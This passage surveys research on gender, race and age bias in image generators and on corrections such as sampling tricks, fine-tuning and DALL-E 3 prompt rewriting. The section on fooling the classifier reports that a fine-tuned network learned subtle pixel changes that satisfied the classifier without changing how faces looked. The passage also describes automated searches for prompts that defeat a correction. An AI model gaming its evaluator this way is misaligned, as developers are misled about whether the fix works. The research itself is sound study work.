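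The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that can analyze images, to describe each person's activity, gaze, pose, expression, clothes and objects without mentioning gender. They built a list of more than 500 visual features for each generator from these descriptions, instead of choosing in advance which differences to look for. They fixed each list before comparing men with women. Gemini then checked the pictures for each feature.

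They also generated men and women with no job in the prompt, to separate the effect of the job from the way a model draws women in general. For each feature,

$$\text{gap due to the job} = (\text{women} - \text{men})_{\text{with job}} - (\text{women} - \text{men})_{\text{without job}}$$

where "women" and "men" are the shares of pictures that show the feature. Bare shoulders, for example, were much more common among women in plain portraits, but the difference vanished when the prompt named a job and the person wore work clothes.

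In all four models, the man was more often doing the job or looking down at the work, while the woman was more often idle or posing. Men were also shown with more of the tools. The combined gap in pose, activity, gaze, framing and objects was generally larger in jobs with fewer women, and this relation was statistically significant in three of the models. The researchers conclude that the difference in posture comes from the job and not from gender alone. This is partly true by design for the features that involve working, because people in a plain portrait have no work to do.

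Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and model, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the model. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test DALL-E 2, but they cite an earlier audit that found that the model drew women smiling with their heads tilted down.

The size of the gap in activity depends on which model describes the pictures. In Gemini's descriptions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, women were performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men. In Claude Sonnet 5.5's descriptions of a sample of the pictures, the gap was 19 points. Every main difference ran in the same direction in both sets of descriptions, so the pattern is more certain than its size. No human raters checked the pattern.

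### Averaging the first steps

The correction in *Strike a POSE* changes the sampling process and leaves the model's weights alone. A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture early, mostly in the first 10 to 25% of the denoising steps. For the first $K$ steps, the method averages the model's predictions for the two genders, and afterwards it uses only the one the user requested:

$$\text{prediction} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{man} + \text{woman}) & \text{for the first } K \text{ steps} \\ \text{requested gender} & \text{after that} \end{cases}$$

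The man and the woman then start from a shared layout. When the model instead started with one gender's prompt and then switched to the other's, the requested gender appeared in only 50 to 81% of the pictures from three of the models.

The table shows results on new pairs of pictures. The first two columns of figures give the average difference in layout within a pair, in standard deviations. The next column gives the percentage of the total gap due to the job that remained after the method was applied, counting gaps in either direction.

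| Model | Layout gap before | Layout gap after | Job-related gap left | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100.0% |

The layout gap fell by 79 to 97%, but that figure overstates the improvement because opposite differences can cancel out. An older method, Fair Diffusion, cut the layout gap to 0.02 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 but increased the total job-related gap to 129% of its original size. It had reversed some stereotypes. In one pair, for example, the woman mopped while the man stood idle. By the stricter measure, averaging removed 58 to 72% of the gap. Adding an instruction to the prompt removed only 14 to 18%, so layout seems hard to correct through the prompt alone.

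Averaging takes about 1.2 times as much computation, and Chakraborty and colleagues report several side effects. It changed the perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs, which is a serious problem for anyone who also wants to control the racial mix. Claude rated 21% of the women as ambiguous in gender, up from 13% before averaging, and women wore jewelry slightly more often. The gap in activity closed partly because fewer men were shown performing a task. Depending on the model, the share of men doing so fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points, while the share of women rose by 3.4 to 10.2. Differences in expression and clothing mostly remained, as did more than half of the age gap.

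### What a perfect head count would miss

The prompts in *Strike a POSE* asked for equal numbers of men and women, and the models nearly always drew the requested gender. The disparity score for gender was therefore close to 0 before any correction, even though the images showed men working and women posing. In the Midjourney experiment, counting people by race might have shown that a picture included both Black and white people, but not that the doctor and the patients had swapped the races given in the prompt.

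Meeting a representation target for one group can even make a picture worse. In *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (Africa Is Country, 2024), Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens describe running the prompt "British slave trader" 100 times in Midjourney. Ninety-six pictures showed Black people as the traders, mostly men posing like chief executives. These pictures would score highly on a count of Black people in positions of power, although they present the victims of the British slave trade as the people who ran it.

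Audits based on single portraits may also understate stereotyping in longer work. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that the commercial models it tested generally produced more stereotyped results in storyboards and comics than in photos. For Google's Nano Banana 2, the bias score for English prompts was 17.4 percentage points higher in storyboards than in photos, and 27.5 points higher in comics. Google's Nano Banana Pro showed a similar trend. Two open models scored near zero, largely because they followed the instructions poorly.

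Even if an image generator showed exactly the intended mix of people in every job, counting them would not reveal stereotypes in how it portrays them, such as who leads the meeting, who does the work and whose house is in disrepair.

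## Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion toward a chosen mix of people

Because Stable Diffusion's weights are public, outside researchers could fine-tune it to draw a chosen mix of people for a prompt like "a CEO" without adding words to the prompt. Their goal was more ambitious than that of OpenAI's fine-tuning test on GLIDE, which was meant only to undo the effect of a filter. None of them fine-tuned DALL-E 2, whose weights OpenAI kept private.

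### Training on synthetic portraits

The simplest approach is to train the model further on pictures that show the desired mix. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, made about 89,000 such pictures with another image generator, SDXL. They wrote prompts by combining 170 professions with 57 ethnicities, three gender terms, three age groups and details such as clothing and location, then used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to make the prompts more descriptive. Roughly half the prompts described men and half described women, and only 596 described a non-binary person.

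The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on these images in two ways. In one version, the captions stated the person's ethnicity and gender. In the other, they left both out, so the caption for a picture of a Korean woman working as a doctor would mention only a doctor. Such captions resemble the plain ones that Seshadri and colleagues suggested.

To test the results, the researchers generated ten images for each of 340 prompts that named no gender or ethnicity. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, labeled perceived gender and skin tone. The researchers divided the less common group's share by the more common group's share and counted a ratio of at least 0.8 as fair.

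| Model | Women | Ratio of women to men | Light, medium and dark skin | Ratio of dark to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 0.45 | 81%, 2%, 18% | 0.22 |
| Captions state identity | 47% | 0.89 | 57%, 12%, 32% | 0.55 |
| Captions omit identity | 61% | 1.57 | 61%, 21%, 18% | 0.29 |
| SDXL, original | 32% | 0.46 | 91%, 1%, 8% | 0.08 |
| Captions state identity | 31% | 0.45 | 85%, 2%, 14% | 0.16 |
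| Captions omit identity | 38% | 0.61 | 74%, 14%, 12% | 0.16 |

The paper's summary reports improvements of 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender. These figures match the rises from 0.22 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 0.89 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they are large partly because the starting values were low. After fine-tuning, people with dark skin were still about half as common as people with light skin. SDXL improved less and failed the 0.8 test on both measures.

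The table also pools all 340 prompts, so its shares, like the entropy scores from Luccioni and colleagues, don't show whether the people pictured in individual jobs became more evenly mixed.

The skin-tone results also rely on BLIP-2's labels, which are unreliable for skin tone. When the researchers labeled 750 images themselves, BLIP-2 agreed with them on gender 99.9% of the time but on skin tone only 63.4% of the time. They also used BLIP-2's labels to select a smaller training set of 35,600 images, divided equally among the three skin tones. After training on this set, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark skin, a more even mix than after training on all 89,000 images. Balance seems to have mattered more than quantity, but the same classifier selected the training images and scored the output.

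Fine-tuning did not seem to make the pictures worse. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred faces from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 over those from the original model 64.1% of the time. The training images came from a newer generator, which may explain the preference.

All four authors worked at Runway, a company that sells AI tools for making images and video. They promised to release their prompts and the code for generating the training images, but not the fine-tuned models, and Runway's web page for the work by Esposito and colleagues includes the same promise. A year later, one of the four, Ghadiyaram, wrote in *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* (2024) that the company had deployed its "diversity fine-tuned model". The post is evidence that at least one company used this kind of correction in practice, but it doesn't name the product. It also repeats the figures of 150%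 and 97.7%, which probably come from the original experiment rather than from customers' pictures.

### Deciding which faces to change

Esposito and colleagues trained the model on examples but did not check during training which people it generated. Shen and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and Sea AI Lab, instead trained Stable Diffusion on feedback about its own output. At each training step, the model generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the perceived gender or race of each face. Software then finds the smallest reassignment of these categories that would give the batch the target distribution, and training adjusts the model's weights toward that reassignment.

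To find the smallest reassignment, the software starts with a list of target labels, one per picture. It then uses optimal transport to match labels to faces so that the total distance between the labels and the classifier's probabilities is as small as possible. With two genders, this means sorting the faces by the classifier's probability that each is a woman and giving the "woman" labels to the faces with the highest probabilities.

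Suppose a batch of ten pictures of "a CEO" shows nine men and one woman, and the target is an equal mix. With a fixed list of five "man" and five "woman" labels, the woman would keep her label, and the four men the classifier was least sure about would get "woman" labels. But even a balanced generator often produces six men and four women by chance, and training with a fixed list would count that as an error.

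Shen and colleagues therefore draw the labels at random from the target distribution and calculate how often each face would get each label. In the gender experiment, a face counts toward the correction only if it would get the same label at least 80% of the time. The table shows this rule applied to the ten executives, ranked from most to least likely to be a woman.

| Rank | Classifier sees | Chance of a "woman" label | Training target |
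|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 99.9% | Woman |
| 2 | Man | 98.9% | Woman |
| 3 | Man | 94.5% | Woman |
| 4 | Man | 82.8% | Woman |
| 5 | Man | 62.3% | None |
| 6 | Man | 37.7% | None |
| 7 | Man | 17.2% | Man |
| 8 | Man | 5.5% | Man |
| 9 | Man | 1.1% | Man |
| 10 | Man | 0.1% | Man |

The face in second place, for example, gets a "woman" label whenever at least two of the ten random labels are "woman". In this batch, training would push three of the men toward looking like women, keep the woman and four men as they are, and set no target for the other two men.

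The part of the training loss that does this is

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{with a target}} \log p_i(\text{target})$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and $p_i(\text{target})$ is the probability the classifier gives to the target label for picture $i$. The loss is large when a face with the target "woman" still looks clearly male, and close to zero once the classifier sees a woman. Each step changes the weights only slightly, and then the model draws a new batch. For gender, Shen and colleagues used batches of 24 pictures and 10,000 steps.

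### Keeping the rest of the picture

This loss alone would reward anything that satisfied the classifier, including a distorted face or an entirely different scene. Shen and colleagues added two penalties to prevent this:

$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{img}} L_{\text{img}} + \lambda_{\text{face}} L_{\text{face}}$$

For the image penalty $L_{\text{img}}$, a frozen copy of the original model makes a second picture from the same prompt and starting noise. CLIP and DINO, an image model trained without captions, are used to measure how much the two pictures differ. The weight $\lambda_{\text{img}}$ depends on whether the picture needs to change. In the gender experiment, it was 8 if the person in the original picture already matched the target. Otherwise it was 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 for the face, so the model could change the face more freely than the background.

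The face penalty $L_{\text{face}}$ compares each generated face with the most similar one in a collection of real photographs. It makes the model less likely to satisfy the classifier with an unrealistic face.

### Why the exact gradient explodes

Training reduces a loss by using its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. In ordinary diffusion training, the loss depends on a single noise prediction, so the gradient is easy to calculate. Here the loss depends on the finished picture, which takes about 20 denoising steps to make. Changing a weight changes the noise prediction at every step, and also the partly denoised image passed to the next step, which affects every later prediction.

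For the finished image $z_0$, before Stable Diffusion expands it into pixels, the exact gradient has the form

$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta} = -\sum_t A_t\,B_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\epsilon^{(t)}$ for the noise prediction at step $t$. $A_t$ is a number set by the noise schedule. $B_t$ is a product with one factor for each remaining step. It represents how those steps pass on and alter a change made at step $t$.

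Such a product can become very large. If each of 19 remaining steps multiplied a change by 1.5, the final change would be $1.5^{19}$, or about 2,200, times the original. The earliest steps then dominate the gradient, and random differences between pictures grow too. When Shen and colleagues tried the exact gradient on the simple task of matching a fixed image, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 training steps.

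Their adjusted gradient replaces $B_t$ with the identity, which multiplies nothing, and sets $A_t$ to 1:

$$\left(\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}\right)_{\text{adjusted}} = -\sum_t \frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial \theta}$$

This adjustment treats the noisy image entering each step as fixed, even though the weights helped to produce it. It keeps the direct effect of the weights on each prediction and counts every step equally. On the same task, removing $B_t$ was enough to make the loss fall, and setting $A_t$ to 1 made training more stable. The adjusted gradient is no longer the true gradient of the loss, so the justification for using it is mainly empirical.

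### Results for jobs outside the training set

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts of the form "a photo of the face of a firefighter, a person", using 1,000 occupations. They tested the model on 50 other occupations, including violinist, butcher and fence erector. In the main experiments, they trained only a small set of added weights in the text encoder and left the denoising network unchanged. Each run took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

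The table gives the average disparity score, which is 0 for an equal mix. The researchers used different classifiers for training and evaluation, so the model could not score well just by exploiting errors specific to the training classifier.

| What the training targeted | Gender disparity | Racial disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
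| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A gender score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17, and 0.16 to a split of 58 to 42. With this many pictures per job, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.1 for gender and 0.06 for race, so the joint correction scored close to the best that could be expected. For electrical and electronics repairers, gender disparity fell from 0.84 to 0.11. For cardiologists, whom the original model already split evenly by gender, it rose from 0 to 0.10, which could be due to chance.

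Training on race alone did not reduce gender disparity, which rose from 0.67 to 0.74, a small change given how much the jobs varied. The race-only alignment loss does not reward a more even gender mix.

The correction also carried over to pictures of more than one person. When prompts asked for two people in the same job, gender disparity across all the faces fell from 0.43 to 0.18. With three people, it fell from 0.42 to 0.16.

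### A target other than equality

The same method can aim for an uneven mix, as Shen and colleagues showed with age. They counted people up to 39 as young and anyone older as old, and aimed for 75% young and 25% old in every job while also balancing gender and race. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race so that the model couldn't meet it by, for example, making white women young and Black men old.

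On average, 20.2% of the people the original model drew were old, but the share varied widely between jobs, and every senator it drew was old. After age training, the average was 24.8%, and the variation between jobs had fallen by about two-thirds. Gender and racial disparity remained at 0.15 and 0.09.

This experiment also showed that the earlier correction, which balanced gender and race but had no age target, had reduced the share of old people from 20.2% to 14.7%.

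### Prompts unlike the training prompts

The correction was weaker on prompts written more freely. Shen and colleagues tested it on 40 captions from a public image collection, including "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." After the joint correction, gender disparity was 0.32, twice the score for the standard job prompts. Racial disparity fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

The results also varied between prompts. For "A chef in a white coat leans on a table", gender disparity fell from 0.84 to 0.03, but for "portrait of a flamenco dancer" it fell only from 0.76 to 0.59. For "English writer and essayist", racial disparity fell from 0.50, the maximum, to 0.38. That prompt gives a nationality, so an equal racial mix is less clearly the right target.

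In another experiment, the researchers added prompts about sports, personal descriptions, and jobs with a style or setting to the standard job prompts in the training set. This reduced gender disparity for some kinds of prompts, from 0.56 to 0.37 for sports and from 0.37 to 0.18 for personal descriptions. The broader training also seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

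The researchers checked for damage elsewhere by comparing pictures from the original and corrected models for 19 prompts that real users had written. The lead author's impression of this small set was that most pictures looked similar, but some faces had unnatural skin, some cartoons were noisier, and the corrected model seemed worse at drawing the rapper Snoop Dogg. When a prompt asked for a painting of a "woman", the corrected model still drew women. It drew more Asian women than before, but not more Black or Indian women.

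### When the model fools the classifier

Shen and colleagues also compared the effect of training different parts of the system to balance gender.

| Part trained | Gender disparity | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Five embeddings placed before the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Denoising network | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and denoising network | 0.17 | 0.80 |

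The five learned embeddings, which resemble the learned additions in ITI-GEN, worked almost as well as fine-tuning the text encoder. Much of the gender correction therefore does not require changing the model's weights.

Training the denoising network reduced measured disparity slightly more than training the text encoder did, and it changed the pictures less. When the lead author inspected the pictures, however, he found that some faces had unnatural skin and that the classifier's label for some of them did not match the gender he saw. The network had learned to make small changes that affected the classifier without changing how the person looked to a viewer, which could partly explain a high similarity score.

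Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the text encoder or the added embeddings, which have less control over individual pixels. The problem affects any correction that uses a classifier to guide training. Testing with a second classifier helps, but similar classifiers may make the same mistakes, so a person still has to look at the images.

The classifier also limits who the correction can help. It recognized only two genders, so training could not improve the representation of non-binary people. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on faces may marginalize people with unusual facial features, and that fixed racial categories leave out people of mixed background.

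### Four simpler methods

The researchers tested four other corrections on the same 50 jobs. These methods change the prompt, its embedding, the weights that process the embedding, or the noise prediction.

*How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested adding a phrase to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". The phrase doesn't specify which gender to draw, unlike the words OpenAI added for DALL-E 2. In the paper's test of Stable Diffusion on two jobs, human raters' labels gave a gender disparity of 0.82 without the phrase and 0.68 with it. But adding an unrelated phrase, "if honesty is the best policy", reduced the disparity further, to 0.53. Raters judged about three of every nine pictures to be good with the gender phrase, compared with 8.5 of every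 nine without it. The researchers do not recommend the phrases as a practical correction.

debiasVL removes information about gender from the prompt's embedding. It comes from Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. The method compares the embeddings of prompts that differ only in the unwanted attribute, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", to find the direction that separates them. In the simplest case, with one direction $v$ of length 1, it changes the embedding $z$ to

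$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

The new embedding has no component in the gender direction. This doesn't guarantee an equal mix of genders in the images, because the generator may still produce mostly one gender by default.

Unified Concept Editing changes the layers where the denoising network combines the prompt with the picture. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new weights $W$ for these layers with a formula instead of gradual training. The new weights minimize

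$$\sum_{\text{edited}} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{preserved}} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

where each $c$ is a concept's text embedding. The first sum moves the output for a concept such as "doctor" toward a new value $v_i^*$, which includes adjusted amounts of "male" and "female". The second keeps the output for other concepts unchanged. The software generates test pictures, measures their gender mix and repeats the edit until the mix is within five percentage points of the target. It then protects that job from changes while it edits the others.

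*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, Concept Algebra, that works during sampling. It finds the part of the network's internal representation that corresponds to a concept such as gender and changes only that part. Shen and colleagues tested the method only for gender.

The table shows the results of their comparison, in which each method targeted one attribute at a time. The similarity scores are for the gender correction.

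| Method | Gender disparity | Racial disparity | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 | – |
| Ethical sentence | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| debiasVL | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.47 | Not tested | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

With a gender disparity of 0.98, debiasVL produced images of only one gender for almost every job. But this result depends heavily on the setup, so a developer could not safely assume that the method would help. When Shen and colleagues used a shorter prompt, "A photo of a" followed by the job, debiasVL reduced gender disparity in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.61 to 0.38. With the same prompt but the smaller set of training jobs from the original debiasVL work, it raised disparity to 0.92.

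Unified Concept Editing did much better in its developers' own test. Gandikota and colleagues reported that, across 35 jobs, it reduced the average deviation from an equal gender mix from 0.67 to 0.22, while Concept Algebra reduced it to 0.43 and debiasVL to 0.55. For two genders, their measure equals the disparity score. They tested the method on jobs it had edited, whereas Shen and colleagues used it to edit 37 jobs and tested it mostly on others. The method therefore seems to work well for the jobs it edits but to generalize poorly to others.

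The comparison favors fine-tuning because the training and test prompts used the same template, and Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations. Still, fine-tuning also did best on the freely written prompts, where its gender disparity was 0.32, compared with 0.51 for both the ethical sentence and Unified Concept Editing.

Gandikota and colleagues also showed why developers may need to correct several attributes together. Before any correction, men made up about half of the people the model drew for "a black person" but 96% of those it drew for "a native american person". A change that made the model draw more Native Americans could therefore also raise the share of men in its pictures.

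### Fair Diffusion and the random switch

Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) describe in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, changes a model's output without training it toward a new default. It uses a list of jobs with known biases. When a prompt mentions one, software randomly chooses whether to steer toward "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse. It then adjusts the noise predictions in that direction as the picture forms.

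This method adds a term to classifier-free guidance that pushes the image toward one gender, chosen at random, and away from the other. The user's prompt and the model's weights stay the same. As with the words OpenAI added to DALL-E 2 prompts, the random choice sets the mix, so a developer who wants 70% of one gender can change the probabilities.

Friedrich and colleagues tested the method with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 150 occupations, of which 86 leaned male and 64 leaned female. After the correction, the median share of women in each group was between 46% and 54%, but some individual jobs remained outside that range. "Dishwasher" was especially difficult because the model often drew the machine. Instructions for non-binary people also gave unreliable results.

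Fair Diffusion needs no training and is easy to adjust, but it corrects images only for the jobs on its list. Shen and colleagues give this limit as a reason to prefer fine-tuning, which improved results for jobs that were not in its training prompts. Their method still depends on a list, the set of prompts chosen for training.

### Searching for prompts that bring the skew back

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, tested the fine-tuned model from Shen and colleagues on a wider range of prompts. Their software has a language model write a prompt piece by piece, with instructions not to reveal the person's gender or race. At each stage, it scores several possible continuations by

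$$\log P(\text{prompt}) + \lambda \log P(\text{group} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first term favors natural language, and the second favors prompts that are likely to make the image generator draw a chosen group, such as men. Simple classifiers estimate this likelihood from the generator's internal activity, averaged over several pictures. The software keeps the best continuations and repeats the process until the prompt is complete.

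For each method of writing prompts, the researchers started with 100 prompts, removed any that revealed the person's gender, and generated ten pictures from each remaining prompt. The table shows the average share of men.

| Source of the prompts | Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Job prompts from Shen and colleagues | 53% | 49% |
| Language model asked for neutral prompts | 69% | 59% |
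| Language model asked to favor men subtly | 85% | 73% |
| Automated search for male-leaning prompts | 91% | 76% |

The corrected model drew an almost even mix for the job prompts and mostly men for prompts chosen to favor them. The correction still helped, since every set of prompts produced fewer men than it did with the original model. The search added little beyond asking a language model for biased prompts, because their results, 73% and 76%, differ by less than the margin of error. When the search was for prompts that favored women, the corrected model drew 42% women, compared with 66% for the original.

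The correction for race showed a similar weakness, even without the search. For the job prompts, 28% of the people the corrected model drew were labeled white, a category that in this classifier also covers Middle Eastern and Latino people. That was close to the target of 25%. With ordinary prompts from the language model, the share labeled white rose to 48%, and the share labeled Black fell from 23% to 13%.

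Small changes to the prompt could still reverse the gender of the people drawn. The corrected model drew only women for a "futuristic lab scientist" with a lab coat and goggles, and only men for a "bespectacled scientist in a modern laboratory". Shen and colleagues had trained the model mainly to vary the people it drew for job titles. Words about glasses, clothing and equipment have their own associations, and the correction seems to have removed only some of them.

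These results measure how badly the correction can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users. The screening for gendered prompts may also have been imperfect. One example Plitsis and colleagues give from their tests of the original model describes a doctor as committed to "her patient's well-being".

Plitsis and colleagues also tested DiffLens, which corrects Stable Diffusion by adjusting its internal activity as it makes a picture. It overcorrected on the standard job prompts, producing only 31% men, but the search found prompts that raised the share to 67%. They suggest adding the prompts they find to the training set of later corrections. This would extend the correction to more kinds of descriptions, but a developer would then need to search the retrained model again.

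## DALL-E 3: a language model rewrites the prompt

In October 2023 OpenAI published a system card for DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, which it was adding to ChatGPT. Users told ChatGPT what they wanted, and GPT-4, the language model behind it, wrote a more detailed prompt for the image model. OpenAI also used this step to correct demographic skew. Like the words it added to DALL-E 2 prompts in 2022, this correction changed the prompt, not the image model. But a language model can read the whole request and put the description of a person where it belongs in the sentence.

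### The skew before the correction

OpenAI first tested an early version of DALL-E 3 with a small group of alpha users. The people in the pictures it generated mostly looked white, young and female. Outside audits of DALL-E 2 had also found mostly white people in its pictures, but usually more men than women, so the gender skew had apparently reversed.

The two sets of pictures aren't directly comparable, because the audits used job titles that didn't specify gender, whereas the alpha pictures came from whatever users requested. If many users asked for women, the pictures would show mostly women even if the model still drew men for "a CEO". OpenAI wrote that the model also leaned toward white, young women by default, but the breakdown it published covered the alpha pictures as a whole.

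A change in the training data may have contributed. The filters for DALL-E 2 had removed a larger share of pictures of women than of men. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. OpenAI said this change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. This time it reported no caption counts and no comparison between models trained with the old and new filters, so the size of the effect is unknown.

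### From a short request to a detailed prompt

OpenAI calls a prompt "grounded" when it specifies the details that matter. "An orange cat dancing to calypso music" is more grounded than "a cat dancing to music", so the image model has less to fill in from its training. ChatGPT was supposed to ground prompts for images of people in the same way, adding descriptions only where the user had given none.

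OpenAI's main example is the request "A portrait of a veterinarian". ChatGPT already expanded this into several more detailed scenes before the correction. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe a more diverse set of people, and published one row of pictures from before the change and one from after. To give an invented example, ChatGPT might write "a middle-aged Black man in green scrubs holding a terrier in a sunny clinic" under the new instructions, so the image model receives the person's age, race and gender as part of the request. The two rows illustrate the intended effect but contain too few pictures to measure how often it occurred.

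In principle, this method avoids some problems of the 2022 correction, whose added words could be ambiguous when a prompt mentioned more than one person. A language model can describe each person separately. It should also detect that "an Italian man" already gives some information about the person's ethnicity.

OpenAI evaluated the rewriting by checking whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. These checks covered only the text of the prompts, and an image can differ from its prompt. OpenAI did not publish counts, by gender and race, of the people in DALL-E 3's images before and after the correction.

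### Six configurations

OpenAI compared two ways to improve the rewriting. One was to tune the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before the user's message. The other was to have a second language model, either GPT-4 or a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-3.5, rewrite ChatGPT's prompt before it reached DALL-E 3. Higher scores are better.

| Second rewrite | Untuned system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
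|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (used at launch) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Each score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent how OpenAI wanted the rewriting to work. OpenAI says the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 does not mean that 64% of prompts or pictures were unbiased.

The second rewrite added 10 to 13 points, while tuning the instructions added 3 to 6. Even with untuned instructions, either second rewrite scored higher than the version OpenAI launched, which scored 64.0. OpenAI chose that version because of trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. A second rewrite makes the user wait for another model to finish before image generation can start.

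The fine-tuned model in this table rewrote prompts, and fine-tuning it did not change DALL-E 3's weights. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned the image generator itself, Stable Diffusion. OpenAI also left the fine-tuned model out of the launch version, so the table is not evidence that fine-tuning corrected DALL-E 3.

### When the rewriting changed too much

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change the meaning of a request, carry its own biases and go against what a user wanted. Early versions often described too much, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human traits to nonhuman things. One rewrite of a prompt about tiny potato kings and their potato subjects added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly hair and a young white woman with freckles.

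Even a correct description could have unwanted effects. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background changed along with the man's appearance. Describing one person could also affect how the model drew another. When a prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an "Asian" man playing the guitar, the woman tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't give her race. Changing the man to "African" didn't make the woman look African.

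OpenAI also warned that its choices might not match the population "of every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". In 2022 it had named the world's population as its target, but for DALL-E 3 it promised a broad range of identities without giving a target distribution. The lack of a target makes it harder to judge whether the correction fell short or went too far.

The rewriting could also add stereotypes. For *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) requested pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. OpenAI's API returned the rewritten prompt with each DALL-E 3 picture, so Alsudais could see what the software had added. It often added gender, race and age, and "diverse" was the most common new word.

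The word "traditional" was also common in the rewritten prompts. It appeared in 88% of those for cooking and 32% of those for coffee, but only 4% for soccer and 1% for working on a laptop. Cooking and coffee also produced the most pictures of people in traditional clothing. Across all five activities, the word appeared in 50% of the rewritten prompts for pictures with such clothing and 17% of those for pictures without it.

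This comparison overstates the effect of the word "traditional" if cooking scenes tend to show traditional clothing anyway, and the word may sometimes have described the food. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview also drew people in traditional clothing, so OpenAI's rewriting can't be the only cause. But some of the added text was more direct. One rewritten prompt included an instruction to show people dressed suitably for a sport "while also reflecting their cultural context". Alsudais judged the clothes in the resulting picture both traditional and impractical for the activity.

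### A balanced total with skewed parts

Two later studies found a fairly even mix of men and women in DALL-E 3's pictures. *Unveiling Bias*, a Fordham University study by Cordero, Zhao and colleagues, used the API to generate 100 pictures for each of 28 prompts about jobs, activities and character traits. One researcher labeled all 2,800 pictures, classifying 48% of the people as male and 47% as white. The next largest groups were Asian, at 22%, and Middle Eastern, at 11%.

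The totals combine groups and prompts with very different results. About 64% of the white people were men, while most people in every other group were women. Women made up 48% of construction workers and 53% of doctors, which suggests a change from the early image generators. But they made up 76% of people in corporate meetings and 72% of those described as affectionate.

| Prompt | Male | White |
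|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 47.5% | 27.3% |
| Nurse | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| Corporate meeting | 24.2% | 38.9% |
| Criminal | 93.9% | 68.4% |
| Unethical person | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Corrupt person | 100% | 93.3% |

Cordero and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's safeguards avoided linking negative traits to groups that already face the most prejudice. This would fit the results for race, but the study has no pictures made without the rewriting for comparison. The model might instead associate corruption with politicians and businessmen, most of whom were probably white men in its training pictures.

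The study's most surprising job result is probably a mistake. It reports that 88.9% of mechanics were women, but the figures for mechanics exactly match those for maids in both the gender and race tables. Someone may have copied the wrong row.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared DALL-E 3 with four other models, using prompts in English and German for 151 jobs. DALL-E 3 drew men and women about equally often overall. It was also the only model that drew white people less than half the time in both languages.

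| Model | White, English prompts | White, German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |
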